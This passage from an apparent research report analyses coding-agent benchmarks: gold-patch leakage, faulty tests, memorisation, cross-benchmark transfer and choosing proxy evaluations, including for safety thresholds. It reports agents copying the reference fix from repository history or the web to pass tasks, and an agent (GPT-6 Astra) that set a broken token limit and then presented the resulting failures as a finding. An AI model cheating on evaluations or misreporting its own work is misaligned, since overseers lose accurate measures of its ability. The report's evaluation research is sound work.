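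Cursor's results show how much this could distort a comparison. If Opus 4.8 at maximum effort and Opus 4.6 both lost 8 points on Pro when they couldn't run code, and the leak raised their scores as much as it did in Cursor's tests, the proxy would score Opus 4.8 about 6 points too high and Opus 4.6 at least 7 points too low. The real distortion could be larger, because copying a working fix helps an agent more when it can't test its own.

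Replacing the tests with a verifier doesn't by itself catch an agent that copies the gold patch. A verifier that compares the agent's patch with the gold patch will almost certainly accept the copy. One that reads the whole rollout could detect the copying, but only if its developers trained or instructed it to check for that.

This is one of the easiest faults to fix in an environment-free proxy. The developer can copy only the files from the base commit, without the later history. Turning off internet access is also easier than in a full run, because the agent has no dependencies to install.

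### A short check

A developer can start by searching the rollouts for access to the repository's history or outside websites, then read the matches to see what the agent obtained. Reading a library's documentation is ordinary work, and a failed search for the fix gives the agent nothing to copy. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* describes this kind of review, in which a model does the first reading and people check its findings. The review found no significant cheating in the final runs, which used repaired images.

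The next step is to rerun a random sample of tasks in a closed container, with the same model, prompt and limits, and compare the results task by task. Suppose that, out of 100 tasks, the agent solves 16 only in the open container and 2 only in the closed one. Its score drops by 14 points, with a standard error of 4.0, which is clear evidence of a leak. If the counts were 10 and 5, the drop would be 5 points with a standard error of 3.8, and the developer would need about 400 tasks to be reasonably sure the drop was real.

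Dan and colleagues cite a separate repair of SWE-bench Pro in which blocking the leaks turned 186 of one model's passes into failures and only 15 failures into passes. Chance alone should produce about as many changes in each direction, so it can't explain most of the 186.

Rerunning only the suspicious passes takes fewer runs, but it overstates the leak's effect because some legitimate passes also fail the second time. Rerunning an equal number of unsuspicious passes in the same closed container gives a baseline failure rate.

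## How often do the benchmark's own tests give the wrong verdict?

The official tests, which the comparisons so far mostly use as ground truth, sometimes give the wrong verdict. They can fail a correct patch, which lowers the score, or pass a faulty one, which raises it. Both errors happen because contributors wrote the tests to check one particular fix, not to tell every good fix from every bad one.

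Wrong acceptances are easier to prove than wrong rejections. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) points out that a single faulty patch that passes shows that a test is too weak. Proving a wrong rejection requires someone to judge whether the failed patch does what the issue asked, and issues are often vague.

The published error rates are also hard to compare. Some are shares of tasks, others are shares of passing patches or of all verdicts, and several come from samples that researchers chose because they looked suspicious. For this reason, Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) decided against combining the rates from the 33 such studies they examined in *Patch correctness in automated program repair*.

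### Wrong rejections on Verified

OpenAI's February 2026 audit covered 138 of the 500 tasks, namely those that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every problem they reported. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks:

| Fault | Share of the 138 tasks | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Tests insist on one way of writing the fix | 35.5% | 49 |
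| Tests check behaviour that the description never mentions | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other | 5.1% | 7 |

The task pylint-4551 is an example of the first fault. Pylint includes a program that draws class diagrams, and the issue is a request for these diagrams to show the types declared in the code. The official fix adds a helper function called `get_annotation`, which the hidden tests import even though the issue never mentions it. A patch without a function of that name would fail even if it produced correct diagrams, because the test file would crash on the import before running any tests.

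The tests for sympy-18199 check more than the task describes. The official fix corrected three separate faults in a function that finds roots in modular arithmetic, and the tests cover all three, but the task describes only one.

OpenAI picked the tasks most likely to have unfair tests, so the 59.4% applies only to those tasks. The 82 faulty tasks make up 16.4% of Verified. The true share could be higher, since o3's success on the other 362 tasks shows only that their tests accept o3's solutions.

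METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports a more favourable result from a much smaller check. METR, which evaluates AI systems, had maintainers of three of the projects review 31 patches that had failed the tests, drawn from 27 tasks. They found that the tests had wrongly rejected a patch on only one task (3.7%). With so few tasks, the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 18%. The maintainers would have merged only 68% of the human-written fixes, so they may have turned down some patches that worked.

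Aggarwal and Hu checked all 500 tasks with two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. They gave each model the issue and the hidden tests and asked whether every reasonable fix would pass. They counted a task as too strict only if both models answered no. On 206 tasks where earlier evidence had settled the answer, this method caught 89% of the overly strict tasks and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones.

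It flagged 117 Verified tasks, or 23%. Correcting for the two error rates hardly changes this figure, although the rates come from clear-cut cases and could be higher on borderline ones. In one flagged task, a Django date field crashes when someone enters an enormous year. The only change requested in the issue is to stop the crash, but the test passes only if the output is exactly "0-0-0". A fix that returns what the user typed, as Django already does for other invalid dates, would fail.

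To see how many correct patches such tests reject, Aggarwal and Hu had Opus 5.5 loosen the flagged tasks' tests. They then regraded 2,186 failed patches from the 30 best public submissions, and 61% passed. Counting all the patches that passed as correct would add 33 to 60 tasks to each submission's score, with a median of 45, or 9 percentage points.

That is an upper limit, because a looser test also lets more bad patches pass. When the researchers forced the model to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the patches that had failed now passed. Most of these came from five tasks, and on four of the five, the patches the researchers inspected missed a case related to the reported one. If bad patches passed at the same rate on the flagged tasks, about half the gain would remain, or roughly 23 tasks per submission. Wrong rejections therefore probably lowered these submissions'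 scores by between 5 and 9 points.

### Wrong acceptances on Verified

Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) made an early estimate in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* by studying patches from three systems. According to *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026), an average of 7.8% of the patches that passed were incorrect.

Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, found a much higher figure using stronger tests. GPT-5 first writes extra tests for each issue, covering code around the fix that the existing tests never run. It then writes subtly wrong fixes that pass the official tests. If one of these also passes the extra tests, GPT-5 writes another test to catch it. The researchers then regraded 11,041 passing patches from the 30 leading agents.

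The new tests rejected 2,184 of these patches, or 19.78%. The top agent's score fell from 78.80% to 62.20%, which moved it to fifth place. The average score fell by 14.6 points.

Some of the new tests had the same fault that OpenAI had found in the official ones. When Yu, Cao and colleagues inspected them by hand, they found that the tests for 53 tasks insisted on details of the gold patch, so they rewrote those tests. Leaving these tasks out gives a more cautious result:

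| | Tasks with a newly rejected patch | Share of passing patches rejected | Average fall in score | Rank correlation with the old order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks, after the rewriting | 251 | 19.8% | 14.6 points | 0.82 |
| Without the 53 tasks | 206 | 15.2% | 11.2 points | 0.86 |

How many of the remaining rejections are fair depends on how much a fix should cover. In django-10973, Django has to pass a database password to another program through an environment variable, which can only hold text. The gold patch converts the password to text first. Patches from 25 agents did not, so they would crash if the password were set as a number. All 25 passed the official test, which tries only a text password. Yu, Cao and colleagues count these patches as wrong. But by their summary, the issue calls only for a change in how Django passes the password on, so a critic could say that the new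 test checks behaviour the issue doesn't require.

Two of the researchers read 100 of the rejected patches and classed 47 as logic errors and 35 as incomplete fixes, which handle the main case but miss others. Reviewers would be most likely to dispute the incomplete fixes. If only the logic errors counted, about 9% of passing patches would be wrong, close to the earlier estimate of 7.8%.

METR's main finding is that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the patches that pass the tests. This is a poor measure of wrong acceptances, because the maintainers also rejected patches for bad style or for ignoring a project's conventions, which the tests were not meant to check. Only patches that failed to fix the issue or broke something else count as wrong acceptances.

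### Broken tasks on Pro

Deng and colleagues screened Pro's tests, but OpenAI still found many faults when it audited the 731 public tasks in July 2026. An automated filter first picked out 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents then investigated each one in its container, and a researcher made the final decision, labelling 200 tasks broken. In a separate review, five engineers examined each of the 286 tasks and judged 249 to be broken.

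These counts are 27.4% and 34.1% of the benchmark, which OpenAI summarises as about 30%. Both could be too low, because neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter did not select. OpenAI withdrew the recommendation of Pro that it had made five months earlier. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, complains that OpenAI did not publish its labels for individual tasks, so nobody else can use them to recalculate a score.

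Most of the faults OpenAI describes cause tests to reject correct solutions. In an example from The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the instructions for an Open Library task call for one space where the hidden test expects two. Another Pro task uses tests from when the program Flipt had a bug that made "is not one of" behave like "is one of", so the test requires the program to treat 3 as one of 5, 3.14159 and 4.

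Tests that check too little let incorrect patches pass. In a task from the forum software NodeBB, invited users should be able to register without an email address. Both tests supply an email address, so a patch that still requires one could pass. OpenAI's engineers named low test coverage as the main fault on 9.4% of Pro's tasks, while its agents did so on 4.1%.

Yu, Cao and colleagues' results suggest that lenient tests are more common than that. On 150 Pro tasks, their stronger tests lowered the average score by 16.5 points, slightly more than on Verified. The fall would be smaller over the whole benchmark, because they chose only from tasks that at least one agent had passed. They also counted a task's tests as lenient if even one patch that passed them failed a new test, whereas OpenAI was looking for faults serious enough to make a task unusable.

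### A count of verdicts

Datacurve's audit of Pro rollouts, which found agents copying the fix, also measured how often the tests gave the wrong verdict. The model that reviewed the rollouts judged whether each patch solved the problem. VentureBeat reports that the model disagreed with the official tests about 32% of the time, and that the tests accepted wrong patches 8.5% of the time and rejected correct ones 24% of the time.

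The 8.5% and the 24% must both be shares of all the rollouts, because they add up to the overall error rate of 32.5%. This wording suggests that the 8.5% is a share of the wrong patches and the 24% a share of the correct ones, but the overall rate would then have to lie between the two figures. The error rates for wrong patches and for correct patches are therefore higher than 8.5% and 24%. If half of the rollouts passed, the tests accepted 25% of the wrong patches and rejected 37% of the correct ones.

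In one of Datacurve's examples, the official fix reorganised a private helper function. An agent wrote the same logic inline, which works equally well, but failed because the tests imported something that existed only in the official version.

The 24% may still be too high. Datacurve's judge was a model, and Li found that model judges are more likely to accept failed patches from stronger agents. The roughly 900 rollouts also cover only 30 tasks, so a few bad tests could change the result a lot. Datacurve reports error rates of 0.3% and 1.1% for its own benchmark, DeepSWE.

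### Scale AI's revision of Pro

Scale AI responded by revising the benchmark. In October 2026, Dan and colleagues at Scale AI and Reflection AI released SWE-Bench Pro V2 after repairing 391 of the 731 tasks and discarding 89. They describe the faults as surfacing when agents became good enough to encounter them.

| Main fault | Repaired | Discarded | Usual effect on scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests require something the instructions never state | 119 | 22 | Down |
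| Instructions contradict the tests | 10 | 5 | Down |
| Grading scripts or container at fault | 228 | 19 | Down |
| Tests miss part of the change | 1 | 33 | Up |
| Instructions give away the solution or the tests | 18 | 4 | Up |
| Other | 15 | 6 | Unclear |

The 480 tasks in the table make up 66% of the benchmark, but this is not a corrected version of OpenAI's 30%. About half of the 480 had problems with the grading scripts or container. Many of the repairs to these only stopped the scripts from running unnecessary tests, which prevents crashes and timeouts but does not necessarily change a verdict. The first, second and fourth rows are closest to OpenAI's categories and total 190 tasks, or 26% of the benchmark.

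Dan and colleagues added missing requirements to the instructions and discarded a task if its hidden tests were at fault. They did not loosen any of the tests. In one task, agents had to make a security scanner list the applications on a Mac. The original instructions led agents to report one application as "Sample.app", but the test required "Sample". After Dan and colleagues added an instruction to remove the ".app" ending, all five systems in the comparison solved the task.

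They examined 27 repaired instructions of this kind. Every configuration had failed 18 of those tasks in the original version, and all of the leading systems now solve 15 of the 18. Claude Opus 5 has the best score on V2's 642 tasks, at 99.4%. These results suggest that wrong rejections caused many of the strong models' remaining failures on the original version. The results provide little evidence about wrong acceptances, because the engineers discarded tasks with weak tests instead of writing better tests, and they may have missed some of those tasks.

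### Passing a broken task

Models also pass many of the tasks that auditors consider broken. The best published score on the original Pro, 80.3%, corresponds to about 587 passes. If the engineers' count of 249 broken tasks is right, only 482 tasks are sound. Even a model that solved every one of them would need

587 − 482 = 105

more passes, all on broken tasks. With the lower count of 200 broken tasks, it would still need 56.

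Lenient tests cannot explain all of these passes. The engineers named low test coverage as the main fault on about 69 tasks (9.4% of 731). Even if the model passed all 69, at least 36 of its passes were on tasks whose main fault should have made passing harder. Using the agents' lower counts, the minimum is 26. Models also pass tasks that were called faulty on Verified. Claude Opus 5 fails only 15 of the 500 tasks, so it must pass at least 67 of the 82 that OpenAI called faulty.

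There are several possible reasons:

- A strict test accepts one of several reasonable fixes, and a model may happen to choose that one or work it out from similar code nearby.
- The engineers often gave a task more than one label, so some of the 36 may also have weak tests.
- An agent that finds the official fix in the repository's history or online gets every hidden detail right.
- A model may remember the details from training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 Verified tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, in one case after recalling that a later version of Django had a parameter the tests required.

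Strict tests favor models that know or guess what the original programmer did. Such models can pass some broken tasks, so scores can exceed 66% even on a benchmark where 34% of the tasks are broken. On Verified, the 30 best public submissions resolved an average of 31% of the tasks that Aggarwal and Hu flagged, compared with 88% of the others, so the flagged tasks accounted for more of the gap between the agents' scores and a perfect score.

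### Checking a proxy against imperfect tests

When a verifier disagrees with the official tests, the verifier may be right. If Datacurve's judge was correct every time, a perfect verifier would agree with Pro's tests on only about 68% of those patches, and a developer who trusted the tests would reject the verifier as unreliable.

The same problem limits AUC. For a verifier that only accepts or rejects, AUC is (a + 1 − b) / 2, where a is the share of passing patches it accepts and b is the share of failing patches it accepts. If 20% of passing patches are wrong, as Yu, Cao and colleagues found, and 18% of failing ones are correct, as the lower estimate from Aggarwal and Hu's data roughly implies, a perfect verifier would have an AUC of (0.80 + 1 − 0.18) / 2, or 81%. Dockerless, the best verifier in Zeng and colleagues' comparison, also scored 81.0 on Verified. It could still be imperfect,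 because its disagreements with the tests could all be its own mistakes. But a verifier with a higher AUC would not necessarily be better at recognising correct patches.

A verifier that scores better might only be better at predicting the tests. One that has access to the hidden tests, like Ugare and Chandra's, can correctly predict that a pylint patch without `get_annotation` will fail them, but it would be wrong to judge the patch incorrect for that reason. A verifier trained on test results without access to the tests will probably pick up a similar bias, such as favouring patches that resemble the official fix.

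Calibration doesn't remove these errors if the labels come from the tests. Suppose an agent really fixes 70% of issues, and the official tests accept 85% of correct patches and 20% of wrong ones. Its official score is 0.7 × 85% + 0.3 × 20% = 65.5%, and a verifier perfectly calibrated to those tests will also give 65.5% rather than the true 70%. PACE has the same problem because it learns to predict official scores. Predicting the official score is useful for forecasting a leaderboard result, but not for deciding whether an agent's patches are safe to use.

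Environment-free rollouts and subsets are less exposed because the official tests still grade them, so the same errors affect both the proxy and the full run. But by the formula for grader error, the errors in this example also shrink every measured difference to 65% of its true size. A 10-point loss from not being able to run the code would appear as 6.5 points, so earlier studies may have underestimated such losses.

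Rankings are also an unreliable reference. Stronger tests changed the position of all 30 leading agents on Verified, and counting the patches that passed Aggarwal and Hu's looser tests would move 28 of 30, some by as many as 10 places. These agents' scores are close together, so small corrections easily reorder them. Still, when a proxy reverses the order of two neighbouring models, the official order may be wrong.

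A developer can estimate how often the verifier and the tests are wrong by having engineers judge a sample of patches from the issue alone, without seeing either verdict. The sample should include patches on which the verifier and the tests agree, because a verifier that has learned the tests' errors will repeat them there. Suppose the two agree on 80 of 100 patches, and the engineers find that both are wrong on 5 of those. On the other 20, the engineers agree with the verifier 8 times and with the tests 12 times. The verifier is then right on 75 + 8 = 83 patches and the tests on 75 + 12 = 87. The gap is 4 patches, compared with the 20 that the agreement rate would suggest if the tests were assumed to be always right.

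## Do gains on Verified carry over to Pro and to other software work?

Developers use a proxy harness to estimate the result of a full run on the same tasks. This is separate from transfer, which is whether a model that improves on one set of tasks also improves on another. Even a perfectly accurate full run of Verified can be a poor guide to performance on Pro, or on the work a company wants an agent to do.

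### Models scored on both sets

Few evaluators have run several models on both Verified and Pro in one scaffold. Singhal and colleagues came closest, testing 11 model versions in OpenHands. Lightning is the smaller of their two Nemotron models, and Super is the larger. The versions differ in how many tokens of software data the extra training stage used and in how much fine-tuning followed.

| Model | Extra training, billion tokens | Fine-tuning | Verified | Pro |
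|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lightning | 0 | Full | 60.7% | 32.0% |
| Lightning | 100 | Full | 64.1% | 34.9% |
| Lightning | 200 | Full | 64.3% | 35.8% |
| Lightning | 300 | Full | 63.5% | 36.3% |
| Lightning | 500 | Full | 64.5% | 35.5% |
| Super | 0 | Short | 71.3% | 52.1% |
| Super | 65 | Short | 71.9% | 51.7% |
| Super | 280 | Short | 72.1% | 52.2% |
| Super | 0 | Full | 72.9% | 53.9% |
| Super | 65 | Full | 72.5% | 52.4% |
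| Super | 280 | Full | 74.3% | 51.8% |

Every version of Super scores higher than every version of Lightning on both Verified and Pro. But of the 25 pairs of versions of the same model, nine rank in opposite orders on Verified and Pro. The versions in each of those nine pairs are at most 3 points apart on Verified, and Singhal and colleagues warn that differences of one or two points may be noise.

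Extra training improved Lightning on both benchmarks but improved Super only on Verified. For Lightning, 500 billion more tokens added 3.8 points on Verified and 3.5 on Pro. For Super after full fine-tuning, 280 billion more tokens added 1.4 points on Verified, while the Pro score fell by 2.1.

The gap between the two scores also varies with how high the scores are, from about 29 points for Lightning to about 20 for Super. Odds, the number of tasks solved divided by the number failed, give a steadier comparison. A model that solves 60% of tasks has odds of 1.5, and one that solves 90% has odds of 9. Under the Rasch model, making every task harder by the same amount divides the odds of solving each one by a fixed number. The last column below shows each model's odds on Verified divided by its odds on Pro. The scores for the first two models come from the Dockerless study, and Anthropic reported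 the Claude scores.

| Model | Verified | Pro | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Lego-8B | 41.2% | 16.1% | 3.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 59.6% | 32.3% | 3.1 |
| Lightning, 500 billion tokens | 64.5% | 35.5% | 3.3 |
| Super, full fine-tuning only | 72.9% | 53.9% | 2.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 88.6% | 69.2% | 3.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 95.0% | 80.0% | 4.8 |

With a ratio of 3, a model that rises from 60% to 65% on Verified should rise from 33% to 38% on Pro, and one that rises from 90% to 95% should rise from 75% to 86%. A one-point gain on Verified therefore corresponds to about one point on Pro when the Verified score is in the low 60s, and about two points when it is in the low 90s. The step from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5 fits this fairly well, with gains of 6.4 points on Verified and 10.8 on Pro.

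The rule is too loose to convert a model's score on one benchmark into its score on the other. The ratios in the table run from 2.3 to 4.8. Within that range, a model that scores 73% on Verified could score from 36% to 54% on Pro.

### Why scores fall from Verified to Pro

When Pro came out, Deng and colleagues reported that most top models scored over 70% on Verified, while the best score on Pro was GPT-5's 23.3%. They attribute the lower scores on Pro to its tasks being harder and more realistic. But looser limits and higher reasoning effort later closed about 18 points of GPT-5's original 47-point gap between the two benchmarks, with no change to the model.

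Pro's tasks differ from Verified's in language, patch size and project. Verified is all Python, while Pro also includes Go, JavaScript and TypeScript. In Scale's first runs on Pro, some models resolved more than 30% of the Go and Python tasks, but results on JavaScript and TypeScript ranged from almost zero to over 30%. Pro's gold patches are also about six times as long as those in METR's sample of 95 Verified tasks, which average about 17 lines, and Scale's resolve rates dropped as the number of lines and files grew. Results also varied by project, with every model below 10% on some repositories and certain models above 50% on others. Since the public part of Pro has only 11 repositories, each written mostly in one language, nobody can cleanly separate the effect of the language from that of the project.

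Memorisation could also widen the fall if models remember more of Verified than of Pro. The commercial part of Pro offers a partial check, because its code was never public. Claude Opus 4.1 dropped from 22.7% on the public part to 17.8% on the commercial part, and GPT-5 from 23.1% to 14.9%. Deng and colleagues reasonably treat these drops as evidence about how well models generalise, but a startup's private code may simply be harder to work in than a popular open-source project.

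### What models remember

OpenAI tested for memorisation directly. For each Verified task, GPT-5 questioned GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. GPT-5 had the task's ID, description, gold patch and tests. It had 15 turns to draw out details, and could change its prompts and write the first words of the other model's answer. After each turn, a judge model rated how much new information about the task had appeared. Since GPT-5 could have given away the solution, a second judge checked the strongest cases for hints, and people then reviewed the published examples.

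All three models reproduced parts of some fixes or task descriptions. Given only the ID of the username task, django-11099, Gemini produced both changed lines of the gold patch. Its version of the ticket was less accurate, with the reporter proposing the regular expression that Django eventually adopted instead of the one Grosse suggested.

The other two examples are a little weaker than they look. OpenAI writes that GPT-5.2 output the exact gold patch for a task about logins without a username. The new condition is word for word the same, but GPT-5.2 placed it a few lines too early, where it would reject anyone who logs in with an email address under a different field name. An agent would still have to read the code to use that memory. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment and four lines of code from astropy. The fix deleted those lines, so a model could know them from an old copy of astropy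 without having seen the fix.

*Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) reports how many tasks each model remembered, which OpenAI doesn't. Its test shows the model only the task's ID and a few pieces of the issue. Every model tested showed clear signs of leakage on more than 65% of Verified's tasks, and recalled lines of the patch or details of the tests on more than 18%. The 18% figure is more useful because a model can often guess the name of the affected file. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Liang and colleagues in which models named the right file path up to 76% of the time for SWE-bench, but also up to 53% of the time for files outside it.

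GPT-5.2 solved the Verified task django-14725 with the help of something it remembered about Django. The task is to add a way to stop a group of web forms from creating new records. The hidden tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, a name that doesn't appear in the issue. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added `edit_only` in about version 4.1, noted that hidden tests would check the new behaviour, and used that name. This is one of the 31 nearly impossible tasks that GPT-5.2 solved, which together are worth 6.2 points on Verified. OpenAI documents recall for only this one, but points gained by recall would not carry over to code the model has never seen.

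On Pro, OpenAI's probe found fewer and milder cases of memorization than on Verified, and no model produced a complete gold patch. This is encouraging, but a 107-line patch is much harder to reproduce from memory than a two-line one, and remembering part of a patch can still help. Agents also have less need to rely on memory on Pro because its task descriptions list the names that the tests use. The probe dates from February 2026, so it doesn't cover the current leading models.

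According to *SWE Atlas* (2026), Anthropic screened Verified, Pro and Multilingual for signs of memorisation when it released Claude Opus 4.7, and excluded the flagged tasks from its headline scores. These scores aren't directly comparable with scores on the full benchmarks.

### Longer tasks spread the models out

Datacurve's benchmark, DeepSWE, has 113 tasks in 91 repositories. Its developers devised the requested features themselves to avoid tasks whose fixes were already public. VentureBeat reports that the reference solutions add 668 lines on average, about five and a half times as many as Pro's, and that the prompts are less than half as long as Pro's.

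Scores for the same group of models spanned about 70 points on DeepSWE and 30 on Pro. In May 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 70% on DeepSWE, GPT-5.4 scored 56%, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 54% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 32%. On Pro, OpenAI reported scores less than a point apart for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4. The lowest-scoring model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored 39% on Pro and zero on DeepSWE.

Longer tasks alone can produce much of the wider gap between models. Suppose one model meets each requirement 98% of the time and another 90% of the time, and a task passes only if every requirement is met. With five requirements, the models would pass 90% and 59% of tasks. With 20, they would pass 67% and 12%, so the gap would grow from 31 to 55 percentage points with no change in either model. Prompts probably contribute too. Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 wrote and ran new tests in more than 80% of their DeepSWE rollouts, but in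 only 28% and 18% of their rollouts on Pro, where the prompt includes an instruction not to modify the tests.

A training experiment at Surge AI, which sells training data, supports the explanation based on length. Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, describe training the open model Kimi K2.7 Code on 1,700 new tasks. Its reward for each attempt was the share of the required checks that passed, or zero if it broke anything that had worked. They then tested it on other benchmarks, including SWE-Marathon, where agents spend hours building complete systems:

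| Benchmark | Tasks | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | 731 | 60.1% | 64.8% | 4.7 |
| DeepSWE | 113 | 31.0% | 43.4% | 12.4 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 89 | 67.4% | 82.0% | 14.6 |
| Terminal-Bench 3 | 74 | 1.4% | 12.1% | 10.7 |
| SWE-Marathon | 20 | 5.0% | 25.0% | 20.0 |

Before this training, the median failed attempt on DeepSWE already passed 86% of the tests for the new feature. The model mostly knew how to do the work but left something out, and being more thorough helps most on tasks where there is more to leave out. Pro had the smallest gain, even though its format is among the closest to the training tasks. Faulty tests may have limited its gain.

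Most of these scores come from single runs, so the individual gains are uncertain. Before training, Kimi scored 31.0% on DeepSWE on the public leaderboard but 26.5% when Mehta and colleagues ran it. However, the improvement across all the benchmarks combined is statistically significant.

Training on tasks other than programming can also raise a model's Pro score. Mehta and colleagues cite their group's earlier work, in which training on long office tasks, with no software engineering, raised a model's Pro score from 20.5% to 26.3%. Pro scores don't always reflect an improvement, either. Super's extra training raised its DeepSWE score from 11.7% to 15.7%, but its Pro score fell.

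### Would maintainers merge the patches?

METR compared Verified's test results with the judgments of four project maintainers, two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest. They reviewed 296 patches by five models, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. Of these, 265 had passed the official tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human fixes, and didn't know who or what had written each patch. They could not run the projects' usual automatic checks, so METR told them that the patches had passed a set of tests. It also asked them not to object to missing tests, which helped the models.

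METR divides each model's merge rate by 68%, the rate at which maintainers accepted human fixes, so a model whose patches they would merge on 34% of tasks scores 50%. After this adjustment, merge rates averaged 24.2 percentage points below the test-based scores, with a standard error of 2.7. Without it, the gap was 34.9 points.

Whether *gains* shrink is less certain. The adjusted merge rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test score, with a standard error of 5.5. Among models that set a record when they came out, the difference was 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, which is no evidence either way. In scikit-learn, merge rates rose faster than test scores.

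Some improvements don't show up in the tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mostly in code quality, where GPT-5 was substantially weaker than the Claude models. The models had one attempt and no feedback, while a human contributor can revise, so METR doesn't conclude that they were incapable of mergeable work. All five models are more than a year old.

### Equal benchmarks, unequal work

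Epoch AI has tested newer models on its own staff's work. In October 2026, it gave six models 11 tasks, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Graders counted how many of the requirements for an employee's work each result met. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65%. They stress that a task scored at 65% has still failed, because someone has to find and fix the rest. Models did better on clearly defined work such as coding than on open-ended work. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a token limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented those failures as a finding about the models.

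The gap widened with the next versions of the two models. Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although they roughly tie on Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks. Neither met the employee standard. There were so few tasks that one or two with very different scores for the two models could account for much of the gap, and most of the work isn't programming. But even on benchmarks, which model leads depends on the subject. In Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, GPT-6 Astra leads Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the general index and trails by 164 to 167 on the software index.

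### What a gain predicts

For models that score between about 60% and 75% on Verified, a gain of more than 3 points in the same scaffold is a good sign that Pro will rise too, but smaller gains predict very little. The evidence comes mainly from two Nemotron models and is strongest for Lightning, whose gains on the two benchmarks were about equal.

Differences between leading systems on Verified are an even weaker guide to their order elsewhere, because systems with neighbouring scores can't be told apart on Verified itself. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) compared neighbouring entries in the top thirty of the public leaderboard, which span 8.8 points. Based on the tasks that only one system in each pair had solved, none of the 29 pairs differed significantly, whereas 14 of 23 pairs did on the larger original SWE-bench.

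For Pro scores between about 30% and 65%, gains on Pro have mostly come with gains on longer tasks, but the size of the gain on Pro doesn't predict the size of the other. Kimi gained 4.7 points on Pro and 12.4 on DeepSWE, while GPT-5.5 led GPT-5.4 by 0.9 points on Pro and 14 on DeepSWE.

Pro is also nearing saturation for the newest models. Dan and colleagues report that 11 systems score between 87.2% and 99.4% on the corrected version. On its 51 hardest tasks, scores range from 52.9% to 98.0%, and the systems rank differently. Gemini 3.8 Flash is 1.7 points ahead of Claude Sonnet 5 on the full set and 29.4 points behind on the hard tasks, though the two ran in different scaffolds.

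Private company code may be harder still. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) reports that Fable 5.1 scored 38.8% in Claude Code, the scaffold in which it reached 99.1% on the corrected Pro. Real-SWE has only ten tasks, so that score could easily be off by 15 points in either direction, but that would explain only a quarter of the 60-point gap.

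## How should a proxy be chosen, calibrated and reported?

There is little published guidance on replacing a full run with a proxy that uses less compute. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of ten governmental members, calls it an open research question whether less compute-intensive versions of an evaluation are good practice. It also leaves most of the detail on agents to other documents. However, guidance on agent benchmarks covers enough parts of the problem to assemble a procedure.

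To illustrate the procedure, suppose a lab has a current model, E, and a new one, F. Its cluster has no containers for the agent to work in, so the lab runs environment-free rollouts on 100 random tasks from Verified and grades the patches with the hidden tests on another machine. All scores for models A to F are made up.

### Name the decision

The International Network advises evaluators to settle the purpose first, because every later choice depends on it. For a proxy, the purpose determines which errors matter:

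| Decision | Most harmful error | Effect of the same 8-point loss for every model |
|---|---|---|
| Watching training checkpoints | The loss changes during training | None |
| Choosing between models | The loss differs between the models | None |
| Publishing a score | Any error in the score itself | Misleading unless corrected |
| Judging a safety threshold | The score is too low | Dangerous |

Comparisons between checkpoints can tolerate the most noise, since another checkpoint soon follows and a mistake is easy to reverse. These comparisons are still risky when training changes how much the model relies on running code. In the invented example, the lab wants to tell customers that F fixes more bugs than E, so it needs a comparison that a full run would confirm.

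### Why a low score is dangerous for safety

A safety test is meant to show whether a model might be capable of something harmful. If a proxy underestimates those capabilities, the developer may release the model without the necessary safeguards, whereas an overestimate usually leads to extra testing or a delay.

OpenAI's 2025 *Preparedness Framework* uses proxies to screen models. Every covered model first takes "scalable evaluations", automated tests with thresholds set in advance. If the model stays below them, an internal safety group may conclude that it lacks the dangerous capability and recommend no further action. The group can also ask for a "deep dive", such as expert testing, but a low score makes that less likely. To guard against misleadingly low scores, OpenAI tests with the best available scaffolds, which rules out an agent that cannot run code, and treats any single result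 as a lower bound on what the model can do.

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes how such results informed a decision. Internal evaluations of a coming model, Astra, indicated significant advances in agentic coding and cybersecurity. From these and expert assessments, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI was preparing another version of the framework, so the details of the process may change.

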